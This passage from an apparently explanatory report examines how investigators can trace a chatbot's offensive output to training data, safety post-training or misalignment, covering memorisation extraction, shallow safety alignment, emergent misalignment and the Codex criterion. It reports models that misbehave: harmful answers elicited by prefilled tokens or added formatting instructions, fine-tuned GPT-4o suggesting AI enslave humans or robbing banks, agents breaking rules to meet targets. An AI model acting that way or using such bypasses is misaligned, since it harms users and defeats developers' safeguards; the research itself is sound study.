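A developer can prepare for such an investigation while training the model. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each training dataset its own tag and trained models to add the right tag to an answer whenever a special debugging token came before the prompt. Without that token, the models answered normally. The researchers used five datasets, including one of safe and unsafe answers, and trained in two stages to resemble a real pipeline.

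The models named the correct dataset for about 96% of held-out questions. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to recognise which dataset an answer resembled, did slightly better, at about 98%. The models may therefore be recognising a dataset's subject and style, as the classifier does, without any special access to what caused their answers. In a further test, the models still named the correct dataset when their answers were a single letter, while methods that matched the answer's text failed. The models did not depend on the answer's wording in that test, but the question itself could have revealed the dataset.

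Tags also identify whole datasets rather than individual pages. "Web crawl" would be a correct tag for most slurs, but it would not narrow down the source. The researchers got good results with 199 tags for individual fictional authors, but it is unknown whether the approach works with millions of overlapping sources. Developers also can't add tags to an existing model without further training, so tags can't trace output already produced by a chatbot that was trained without them.

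### Memorised text after safety training

Post-training can make memorised text rare in ordinary use without removing it from the model. In 2023, researchers showed that ChatGPT could still produce long passages of its training data, although standard tests had suggested that it almost never did. An unusual kind of prompt made it produce training data about 150 times as often. In the strongest case, more than 5% of the output was direct copies at least 50 tokens long. The researchers recovered several megabytes of text for about $200.

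Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such copying through training. They took passages that a model had memorised, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. To measure copying, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a web passage, or 200 of a book passage, and compared its continuation with the original. They counted the continuation as a copy if it contained more than half of the original continuation's words in the same order. They also asked the model for poems and the openings of well-known books, where the user wants exact repetition.

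| Model | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | Requested quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a base model | 33.4% | 15.6% | 26.5% |
| The same model after ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B, with ordinary post-training | 19.9% | 1.2% | 28.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B after ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Switchable version, told not to copy | 7.6% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Switchable version, allowed to copy | 16.1% | 0.4% | 27.5% |

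Ordinary post-training had already reduced copying considerably, though that was not its purpose. ParaPO reduced it further but nearly eliminated the model's ability to quote, which would be a failure when the task calls for repetition. The switchable version, which was also trained on general preference data, kept this ability by letting an instruction turn copying on or off. Its results suggest that the memorised text was still in the model.

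ParaPO trains a model not to repeat its training text word for word, so the model could still retell a racist joke in new words. The output would be just as offensive, but a search for exact matches would be less likely to find the source. Training a model to copy less may therefore make offensive output harder to trace without making it less common.

### When the corpus is secret

Most developers of commercial chatbots don't publish their training data, but an outsider can search other web text as a substitute. Researchers studying ChatGPT downloaded about ten terabytes of web text older than the model and built a suffix array to search it. If a long and unusual passage in the output matches text older than the model, the model has almost certainly memorised it, provided that the passage wasn't in the prompt or a retrieved page. If nothing matches, the passage may still be in the training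 data, because the substitute is incomplete.

An investigator who suspects a particular page can also give the model the page's opening and see whether it continues the text word for word. The continuation has to be long and hard to guess, since any competent model can finish a proverb without having seen that page. As a control, the investigator could run the same test on similar pages published after the model's training ended. If the developer's API reports token probabilities, the investigator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the original passage and to a paraphrase. A much higher probability for the original wording would suggest memorisation, though common phrases also score highly.

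These tests can miss memorised text in a finished chatbot, which may refuse to reproduce the text or may paraphrase it. If the developer has released the base model, the investigator should test that as well. Otherwise, the investigator can ask the developer to search its corpus for the sentence and report the number of matches, their dates and the stage of training that used them. The developer could do this without publishing the corpus, but outsiders would have to trust its answer or find an auditor to check it.

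### Why a match doesn't explain the safety failure

A long, unusual match in the training data shows that the chatbot's sentence about the town came from there, provided that the prompt didn't supply it. The match doesn't show why safety training failed to prevent the sentence. It would look the same whether safety training had never covered insults about towns or an instruction had overridden that training.

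*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests but complied with them when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Pretraining may well have supplied the content of the harmful answers, but it can't by itself explain why the added instruction changed the model's response, because the model had the same knowledge in both cases. The researchers traced this failure to the preference data used in post-training, so a search of the pretraining corpus alone could have found a source for every harmful sentence without finding the cause.

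The investigator should therefore also search the post-training data for similar requests and check how the example answers handle them. OLMo 2's post-training data contains about 1.6 billion tokens, less than 0.04% of all its training data, so a thorough search is practical. If the data contains no refusals to insult towns, a coverage gap becomes more likely. If it contains many, safety training did cover the subject, and the investigator has to find out why that training had no effect on this answer.

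## Comparing the model before and after safety training

Even if the post-training data contains many refusals to insult towns, the model may not have learnt anything from them. To find out, an investigator can give the same prompt to the base model, each checkpoint saved during post-training and the released model, and count how often each one produces harmful text. Comparing the probability that each version gives to the offending reply can also reveal changes too small to show up in a few hundred runs. Both comparisons are possible only if the developer publishes its intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute does with Olmo, or runs the tests itself.

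### Measuring the change in probability

Researchers usually take the natural logarithm of each token's probability and measure it in nats. Adding up these logarithms for all the tokens in a reply gives the logarithm of the whole reply's probability.

Suppose a chatbot's reply about the town is 20 tokens long and contains a slur, and the base model gives its tokens an average log-probability of −1.5 nats. The total is −30 nats, a probability of about one in 11 trillion. Almost any 20-token text is this improbable, so the useful figure is the change from the base model to the released model. If the released model also averages −1.5, post-training did not change the reply's probability. If it averages −2.0, the total is −40, and post-training made the reply e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely. An average of −1.0 would mean the reply became more likely by the same factor.

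If the average is unchanged after safety training, that points to a coverage gap. A lower average points to a safeguard that something in the prompt may have overridden. A higher average points to trained-in behaviour or called-for repetition. These interpretations are consistent with the working labels.

The investigator should run the same comparison on a harmless reply of similar length and style. If that reply also becomes 22,000 times less likely, post-training may only have moved the model away from the style of forum posts, without specifically discouraging insults. If the harmless reply's probability stays the same, the 10-nat difference corresponds to a reward difference of 10β in Korbak's formula.

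The investigator can detect an overridden safeguard only by also varying the prompt. The invented averages below are for the same 20-token reply, first after an ordinary question and then after the same question with a hostile thread above it.

| Explanation | Base, ordinary question | Released, ordinary question | Base, hostile thread | Released, hostile thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
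| Overridden safeguard: the thread outweighs it | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Overridden safeguard: the thread switches it off | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Trained-in behaviour | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

In the second row, the released model is still 10 nats below the base model under the hostile thread, so the safeguard has as much effect as before. The thread raised both models by the same 12 nats. In the third row, there is no gap between the models, so the safeguard has no effect in that setting. A count of harmful replies could be high in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

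Checkpoints can show which stage of post-training caused a change. If the average falls to −1.9 after training on example answers and then rises to −1.0 after preference training, the investigator should examine the preference data. Tulu-3 also began to invert many of the claims it summarised at the preference training stage. Preference data can be poor. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check two widely used sets of answer pairs, and it judged 82.2% of the answers marked as better in one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, to be unsafe. That dataset marks the safer answer in each pair as better, even when both are harmful.

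### Two ways the comparison can mislead

A released chatbot is trained on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from its own, but a base model's training data may contain few or none of these markers. The base model may therefore produce nonsense when the prompt includes them, and a classifier will count that nonsense as harmless. Removing the markers may make the chatbot behave differently from the product people use. The investigator should therefore run both models with and without the markers, and try a plain transcript with a few example questions and answers, which gives the base model a pattern to continue. If the base model looks safer than the released one in only one of these formats, the format is the likely reason.

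The choice of reply can also bias the result. An investigation usually starts with an output from the released model, and such outputs tend to be more probable under that model than under the base model. Averaged over everything the released model writes, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the base model's is never negative. Even if a developer made slurs much rarer overall, the one slur reported in the news might still be more probable in the released model than in the base model. A fairer test uses many harmful replies from another source, such as web pages or a different model, and includes paraphrases, since post-training may have suppressed one wording and left others alone.

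### How deep into a reply the change goes

The total log-probability of a reply doesn't show which tokens changed. If safety training lowers the log-probability of the 20-token reply by 10 nats and the whole drop is at the slur, the slur has become much less likely even after the words that led up to it. If the whole drop is in the first two tokens, the model has become much less likely to start such a reply, but once it has started, the slur is as likely as it was before training.

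Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the change from safety training in two chatbots, Llama 2 and Gemma, was concentrated at the start of answers. They had a version of GPT-3.5 with broken safeguards answer 330 harmful instructions, then compared each chatbot's predictions with its base model's at every token of those answers. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when two models give the same probability to every possible next token and grows as their predictions differ. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

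Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the Llama base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model becomes almost as safe as the chatbot if its first few words are a refusal. Conversely, when the chatbots were given the first several tokens of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful output rose from near zero to more than 50%.

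Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write example answers don't start with harmful text and then refuse, so the model never sees how to recover from a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learnt to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises it for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why most of the learning happens at the opening of a reply. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so the gradients there are small, as they are for memorised text. Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In their measurements on two Llama models, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled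 off at around 0.5, which they describe as a softer version of the assumption. At that level the gradient would be roughly half its maximum, so this mechanism probably explains only part of the pattern.

Researchers in 2026 generally treat the finding as established. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites it alongside a 2025 theoretical result by Ji and colleagues that aligned models tend to revert towards their pretrained state when trained further. But newer training methods can produce a deeper change, so the shallowness comes from the usual methods rather than from safety training itself. Kumar and colleagues trained three models without safeguards on preference pairs in stages, from easy to hard. Compared with ordinary preference training, this lowered the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompt by 13.6 percentage points, and its effect reached beyond the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend*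 (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to an answer. The difference between the model's aligned and unaligned versions was spread across the assessment and peaked near the point of decision.

These experiments used requests for harmful help, which a model can refuse in its first sentence. But a slur can appear in the middle of an otherwise ordinary answer. The reply about the town may begin with its market and its church, so a safeguard that works mainly by opening with a refusal would not be triggered. The investigator would then find that the released model is as likely as the base model to write the slur at that point, even though it reliably refuses explicit requests for insults. A test that used only such requests would miss this gap in the safety training's coverage.

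### What preference training changes inside a model

Two models can differ in their outputs even if their internal workings are almost the same. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this in GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They then compared it with the model's value vectors, which are fixed patterns that make certain words more likely when activated, and found several that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some promoted swear words and others promoted insults such as "idiots". Subtracting just one of them during generation made the output less toxic.

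The researchers then gave the model preference training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's parameters had barely changed, and the toxic vectors were essentially the same, but many small changes elsewhere made the model activate them less. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them, and they restored the toxicity by making the vectors easier to activate.

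Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a follow-up study whose researchers include Lee. They tested four models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its level after preference training and left the rest of the original model unchanged. This produced 23.9% of the full reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and only 3.1% in Llama, much less than expected if quieting these neurons were the main mechanism. The rest came from small shifts spread across the network, including increases in neurons that push the output away from toxic words. The value vectors again stayed almost the same, so the claim that training leaves the ability in place has held up better than the claim about how training suppresses it.

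A released model will probably contain components that promote slurs even if its safety training worked well, so finding them doesn't show that the training failed.

A model's output can also be a poor guide to the information inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) trained probes on models partway through a harmful reply. The signal of harm was weak at the reply's ordinary words, but inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn allowed the probes to detect the harm, and detection was clearer the longer the reply had run. A safeguard may therefore affect only the first few tokens of the output even though information about the harm is available throughout.

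### Millière's argument

The philosopher Raphaël Millière uses some of these findings in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) to argue that current safety training is shallow in two ways. It leaves unwanted abilities in the model, only making them harder to reach with ordinary prompts. It also teaches responses to particular kinds of prompt, so a model that has learnt to refuse questions about bombs will also refuse questions about missiles, but may not refuse a harmful request unlike anything in its training.

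Millière considers the second problem more important. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. A person facing such a conflict can stop to consider which obligation matters more in the circumstances. For example, if a colleague urgently demands a password, a careful employee can compare what would happen if they helped with what would happen if they followed security rules. Millière argues that an ordinary language model has no such process, and that its response depends on which learned tendency the wording of the prompt activates most strongly.

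In this report, a coverage gap is a failure on a request unlike the safety training examples, and an overridden safeguard is a failure caused by a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing the released model with the base model should distinguish them. Once the appeal to helpfulness is removed from the request, the released model should behave much better than the base model only if the safeguard had been overridden.

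Models that reason at length before answering are an obvious challenge to this argument. Millière accepts that OpenAI's o1 resisted manipulation better than GPT-4 in one test, but he gives examples in which DeepSeek's R1 noted a safety concern in its reasoning and still gave the harmful answer. The examples show that written reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer. They come from deliberate attacks on one early reasoning model, so they are weak support for his larger claim that preference training is fundamentally unsuited to the task. *ShallowDefend* is some evidence against that claim, since it trains the assessment itself.

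### Emergent misalignment

If safety training leaves a base model's abilities in place, a little more training might bring the old behaviour back. Researchers disagree about whether this explains emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave at one narrow task makes it misbehave at many others.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about their paper, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues also found that the model behaved differently from one trained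 to comply with harmful requests, which is a reason to doubt that the training had only removed learned restraints.

In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that training GPT-4o on insecure code had broken the controls OpenAI had added to it, and that the model was falling back towards the original text predictor, which imitates people on the internet.

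Comparing an answer's probability across models can help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a villainous answer has an average log-probability of −1.5 nats per token in the base model and −2.0 in the released one. Losing the safety training could bring the average back up to about −1.5, but not to −1.0. If new training makes the answer clearly more likely than it was in the base model, it must have done more than undo the safety training.

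Armstrong and Gorman could not run this test because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model. Instead, they repeated the training on insecure code and looked for signs that the resulting model was behaving like a text predictor. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model proposed a network of "empathy centers". When a Muslim woman asked it about God, it began a sentence with "As a Muslim, I", as if it were continuing her text. Sometimes it produced nothing. They then gave this model and the original GPT-4o prompts about religion and drunkenness, collected 100 responses from each, and asked GPT-4o how likely it was that a human had written each response. GPT-4o rated the retrained model's responses as far more likely to be human.

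Their hypothesis predicts this result, but a model playing a villain would also sound more human than a polite assistant. Armstrong and Gorman list other results that do not fit it well. Training on secure code also made GPT-4o less coherent, but not misaligned. They also could not explain why asking for answers in a programming format made misalignment worse, or why training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also produced it.

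Owain Evans, who worked on the original paper, replied that the important comparison was with the control models. One was trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate reasons. If the misaligned model resembled a base model more than the controls did, that would support Armstrong and Gorman, and he suggested they test this.

### OpenAI's "misaligned persona"

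Researchers at OpenAI proposed another explanation, that the extra training strengthens a type of character the model learnt in pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

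To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, many of which a person can interpret. They trained it on activity from pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after training on the wrong advice. They picked 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the model's activity or subtracting it. Ten of them affected misalignment most, and the strongest of these was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, including a Nazi war criminal and the villain of a fan fiction story. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

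The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was otherwise not misaligned. Missing safety training was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. After training on wrong advice, this model became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. It had no refusal training to lose, so the wrong advice must have caused the misalignment in some other way.

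This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Armstrong and Gorman's hypothesis, but not against every version. The model without refusal training still had other post-training that made it answer as a helpful assistant, and the wrong advice could have weakened that behavior. To rule this out, researchers need to compare misaligned models with actual base models.

### Comparisons with base models

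Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned versions of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, with its public base versions. They produced the misaligned models by training the chat versions on several narrow sets of bad answers, then scored 50 or 100 replies to each test question for harmlessness. On 320 questions designed to reveal harmful behaviour, all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the base model. On 1,414 ordinary user questions, three out of five did. The misaligned models had therefore not simply reverted to their state before post-training.

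Questions on which the base model scored badly still tended to be ones on which the misaligned models scored badly, but the average correlation was about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions. Zhang and colleagues also point out that training the same chat model on different bad data did not always produce the same pattern of harm, as it would have if the base model determined the results. Their tests establish that the scores differed, but not that the misaligned model was always worse. The tests also did not include Evans's comparison of whether models trained on good code are any further from the base model.

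Some results do support a partial return to pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and somewhat misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on harmless text by humans. Good answers don't teach a model to behave badly, so the most likely explanation is that any training on human writing weakens some of what post-training taught. If so, the extra misalignment from the downvoted answers must come from their content.

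Misaligned models can recover quickly, which has seemed to be evidence that their safety training was still there. Wang and colleagues returned the insecure-code model to 0.1% misalignment or less with about 120 examples of secure code. These examples contain nothing about enslaving humans or robbing banks, so they could hardly have rebuilt OpenAI's safety training from nothing. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery, but it found that both the misalignment and the recovery depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. It recommends that future tests control for features such as response length. Until they do, quick recovery is weak evidence for either account.

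### Where the persona comes from

A persona learnt in pretraining might seem to support Armstrong and Gorman after all. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. Adding single features to well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for those most closely connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant patterns before any harmful training, so that training can't have created them.

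These results indicate that the villainous material came from pretraining. Both sides can accept this, since a base model must be able to write a villain's lines to predict a novel. But it can also write a nurse's or a lawyer's, so the material's origin doesn't explain why a chatbot that used to answer as an assistant now answers as a villain. The best-supported explanation is that training on bad answers made the chatbot more likely to answer as one. In this report's terms, that is trained-in behaviour built from pretraining material.

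How much pretraining matters may depend on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used an artificial setting where researchers controlled all of pretraining, and varied the share of misaligned examples. On harder tasks, misalignment seemed to spread later from one subject to others only if the model had seen such examples in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, all four models became misaligned after narrow training on bad data, including one pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI.

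Researchers also still dispute whether "persona" is the right description. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close the base model's internal representation of each test question was to its representation of the harmful training examples. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no single direction for misalignment that carried over from one model to another, and they report that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. On their account, a model trained on bad medical advice has learnt to give bad answers, and it does so most on questions that resemble the ones it trained on. They disagree with OpenAI about the mechanism, but they too attribute the harm to the new training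 and not to a return to the base model.

The same question can arise on a smaller scale when a shop trains a developer's chatbot on its own customer e-mails and the chatbot begins to insult residents of the neighbouring town. The investigator needs to compare the base model, the developer's chatbot and the shop's version, because the shop's version could look normal beside the base model and still be much worse than the developer's chatbot. If the insulting reply has an average log-probability of −1.5 nats per token in the base model, −2.0 in the developer's chatbot and −1.5 in the shop's version, training on the e-mails has probably undone the developer's safety training. The model then behaves as it would with a coverage gap, where safety training never addressed such insults. If the average in the shop's version is −1.0, the investigator should first check the e-mails for insults.

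## Testing whether the model could have answered otherwise

A chatbot that uses an insulting word for a neighbouring town may be unable to recognise the word as an insult. Or it may be able to write a clean answer and detect that the user wants one, but still print the slur. An investigator can test which is true with access only to the finished model.

### The Codex criterion

OpenAI's researchers drew a similar distinction for Codex, their code-writing model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wanted a definition of misalignment that did not depend on whether a language model has intentions. Under their criterion, a model is misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer output A, and both of these conditions hold:

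- the model is capable of giving A instead;
- the model is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

The researchers define "capable" broadly. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it on far less data than it saw in pretraining, or altering its internals, as long as the method brings out an existing ability rather than adding a new one. A model that lacks the ability counts as incompetent rather than misaligned. The researchers present their definition as a set of sufficient conditions for misalignment and admit that it has problems.

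For the question about the town, A is an answer without the slur and B is an answer with it. When a task requires the slur, the user prefers B, so repeating the slur isn't misalignment under the criterion.

### Flawed examples and flawed code

The researchers tested Codex on 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. They then gave Codex each problem in three versions of the prompt. One version began with three correctly solved examples, another began with three examples that had buggy solutions, and the third had no examples. The examples came from the 30 problems and never included the problem being tested.

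Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Its better work after correct examples is good evidence that it could have written better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the researchers assumed without testing that they could easily train Codex to detect the instruction.

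The buggy examples might also have made Codex temporarily unable to write good code. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much, because Codex was trained on public code from GitHub, which contains many similar bugs.

The model is more likely imitating the earlier mistakes. A programmer who has made mistakes in three functions will probably make one in the fourth, so a model that predicts code well should predict another mistake. The criterion still counts this as misalignment, because it compares the output with what the user wanted and what the model could do, whatever the reason for the difference. The model can imitate mistakes without copying training text, and the paper cites a study in which less than 0.1% of the generated code appeared to match the training data.

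Later studies also found that models reproduce bugs, but some of their evidence is harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models did worse when they had to continue a flawed program than when they started from scratch. Part of this drop may have come from the added difficulty of working around the flaw. In the Codex experiment, the flawed code belonged to other problems, so it didn't make the task harder.

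*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that GPT-4 completed 12.27% of bug-prone code correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary code. Bug-prone code may be harder to complete, so the better evidence of imitation is that 44.44% of the tested models' bugs were identical to historical ones.

According to *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), models generated buggy code more often than the fixed version, especially when their training data contained only the bug. They also did so when the fix was more common in the data, so exposure can't be the whole explanation. One of the study's probability measures, based on the least probable token, favoured the fixed code throughout. An investigator who compared only such scores could therefore wrongly conclude that a model would usually give the better answer.

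### Imitative falsehoods

A model can also imitate people's false beliefs. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the model's training text. When they asked the largest version of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They contrast this with GPT-3 answering that 1241 × 123 is 14,812, when it is 152,643. People do not commonly write that the answer is 14,812, so a model that had learnt more from its training data would be less likely to make this mistake.

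The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. They had kept 437 of these after removing questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so some might have exposed a weakness for odd phrasing instead of imitation. They made three checks:

- **Matched controls.** They changed one to three words of a question to make it ordinary trivia with the same form. Changing "mirror" to "plate", for example, would remove the superstition. Larger models did better on these questions, so the form of the questions was not the main problem.
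- **Paraphrases.** They reworded the questions. Scores changed little, as they should if the model has learnt a false belief and not just a reaction to certain wording.
- **Another family of models.** They tested GPT-Neo/J, which had similar training data but played no part in selecting the questions. Its larger versions also did worse.

These checks make it unlikely that wording caused most of the false answers. The researchers acknowledge that other weaknesses related to the meaning of the questions were harder to rule out.

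They also compared models of different sizes. If a model repeats falsehoods because it predicts human text well, a larger model should repeat more of them. The table gives their results for GPT-3.

| GPT-3 model | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
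| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The share of true answers fell as the models grew, partly because of how Lin and colleagues scored the answers. They counted "I have no comment" as true, and small models often gave answers with no useful content. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall steadily. But the scoring does not explain the whole trend, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not score well by being vague.

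The last row of the table is relevant to the Codex criterion. The prompt encouraging truthfulness nearly tripled the share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points. GPT-3 could avoid many falsehoods when prompted to, mostly by saying less. This would be enough for a user who only wanted to avoid a falsehood, but not for one who wanted the right answer. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the town avoids the slur but hasn't shown that it can describe the town politely.

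### Whether larger models still imitate more

The trend did not hold up well in later models. An appendix to *TruthfulQA* reports that at large sizes, models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI began to improve again on the multiple-choice questions. These models also differed from the original GPT-3 in other ways, such as training on human preferences or more heavily filtered data, so the improvement does not show that size alone stops imitation. The improvement was also slow, and on a simple extrapolation an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%.

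*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, which gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. It attributes the declines to four causes: imitation of undesirable patterns, a preference for memorised text over instructions, distraction by an easier task, and misleading examples in the prompt. In an example of the second, larger models were more likely to correct a misspelt sentence after being told to repeat it exactly. Because there are several possible causes, a slur that becomes more frequent with model size is not necessarily imitation. On several of the tasks, Google's PaLM models got worse and then better as they grew, so a slur that becomes less frequent with size could still be imitation.

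*Scaling Language Models* (2021) tested both whether DeepMind's Gopher models, which have up to 280 billion parameters, match the toxicity of their prompts and whether they can recognise toxic comments. Larger models matched a prompt's toxicity more closely, though the effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Larger models were also better at classifying comments as toxic when given 20 examples. The largest scored about 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while the smallest did no better than guessing.

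When the researchers added a prompt telling Gopher to be respectful and polite, toxicity no longer rose with model size. The larger models could evidently produce less toxic text when prompted to, so their greater toxicity without that prompt was not due to a lack of ability.

Among newer models, the trend with size varies. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), whose current version includes models as recent as GPT-5.5, measures how often agents break rules to meet a performance target. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in 36.2% of runs and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in 28.8%. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models showed the opposite pattern, with the larger one breaking rules in 28.8% of runs and the smaller in 43.8%. These violations need not involve imitation, but these results are a reason not to expect a simple trend with size. An investigator should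 treat such a trend as minor evidence and rely more on the controls and paraphrases.

### Applying the tests to a slur

Lin and colleagues compare imitative falsehoods to offensive language, and an investigator can adapt the methods from both papers to a chatbot's slur in three steps:

1. Ask for the same task done acceptably, such as an account of what people say about the town without insults. The answer must still be useful, so the investigator should count refusals separately.
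2. Show the original output to the same model in a new conversation and ask whether it breaks the developer's rules. Include clean replies too, because a model that objects to everything hasn't recognised anything.
3. Reword the original question in several ways, and also ask it about a town that is not the target of a known insult.

The new conversation matters because models often judge their own output more leniently when it appears in their earlier turn than when a user presents it (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Attribution Bias*).

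Suppose an investigator applies these steps to two chatbots. Chatbot A uses a notorious slur for the town's residents. Chatbot B calls them by the name of a local river, which is an insult only in that area. The counts below are invented.

| Test | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Original question: replies with the insult | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Same question, asking for no insults | 2 of 200 | 54 of 200 |
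| Original question in 20 other wordings | 57 of 200 | 62 of 200 |
| Same question about a town with no known insult | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| Insulting replies that the chatbot says break the rules | 57 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Clean replies that the chatbot says break the rules | 7 of 140 | 21 of 140 |

Both chatbots still produce the insults when the question is reworded, but almost never when it names another town, which suggests that they learnt them from text about the original town. Each gave a clean answer to the original question 140 times out of 200, but only Chatbot A can do so reliably on request. Chatbot A can also tell the two kinds of reply apart, since it objects to 95% of its insulting replies and only 5% of its clean ones. It therefore meets both conditions of the Codex criterion and is misaligned, even though it is repeating what it learnt.

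Chatbot B objects to 15% of its replies whether or not they contain the insult. This suggests that it doesn't recognise the insult and that its failure is closer to incompetence. If the insults stop after the investigator explains the local meaning, Chatbot B can follow the rule when given that information. This shouldn't count as an ability it already had, because the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The developer still needs to fix the failure, because residents are insulted whatever its cause.

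Chatbot A's results don't show why it failed to use its ability. Either a coverage gap or trained-in behaviour could produce the same counts, and the investigator would still need the base model to tell them apart.

### How well models judge their own output

Even before chatbots were common, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) found in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* that pretrained language models could recognise toxicity in their own output "to a considerable degree". They then used a written description of the unwanted behaviour to make such text less likely, without changing the model's parameters. This is evidence for both conditions of the Codex criterion, since the models could identify the problem and produce better text.

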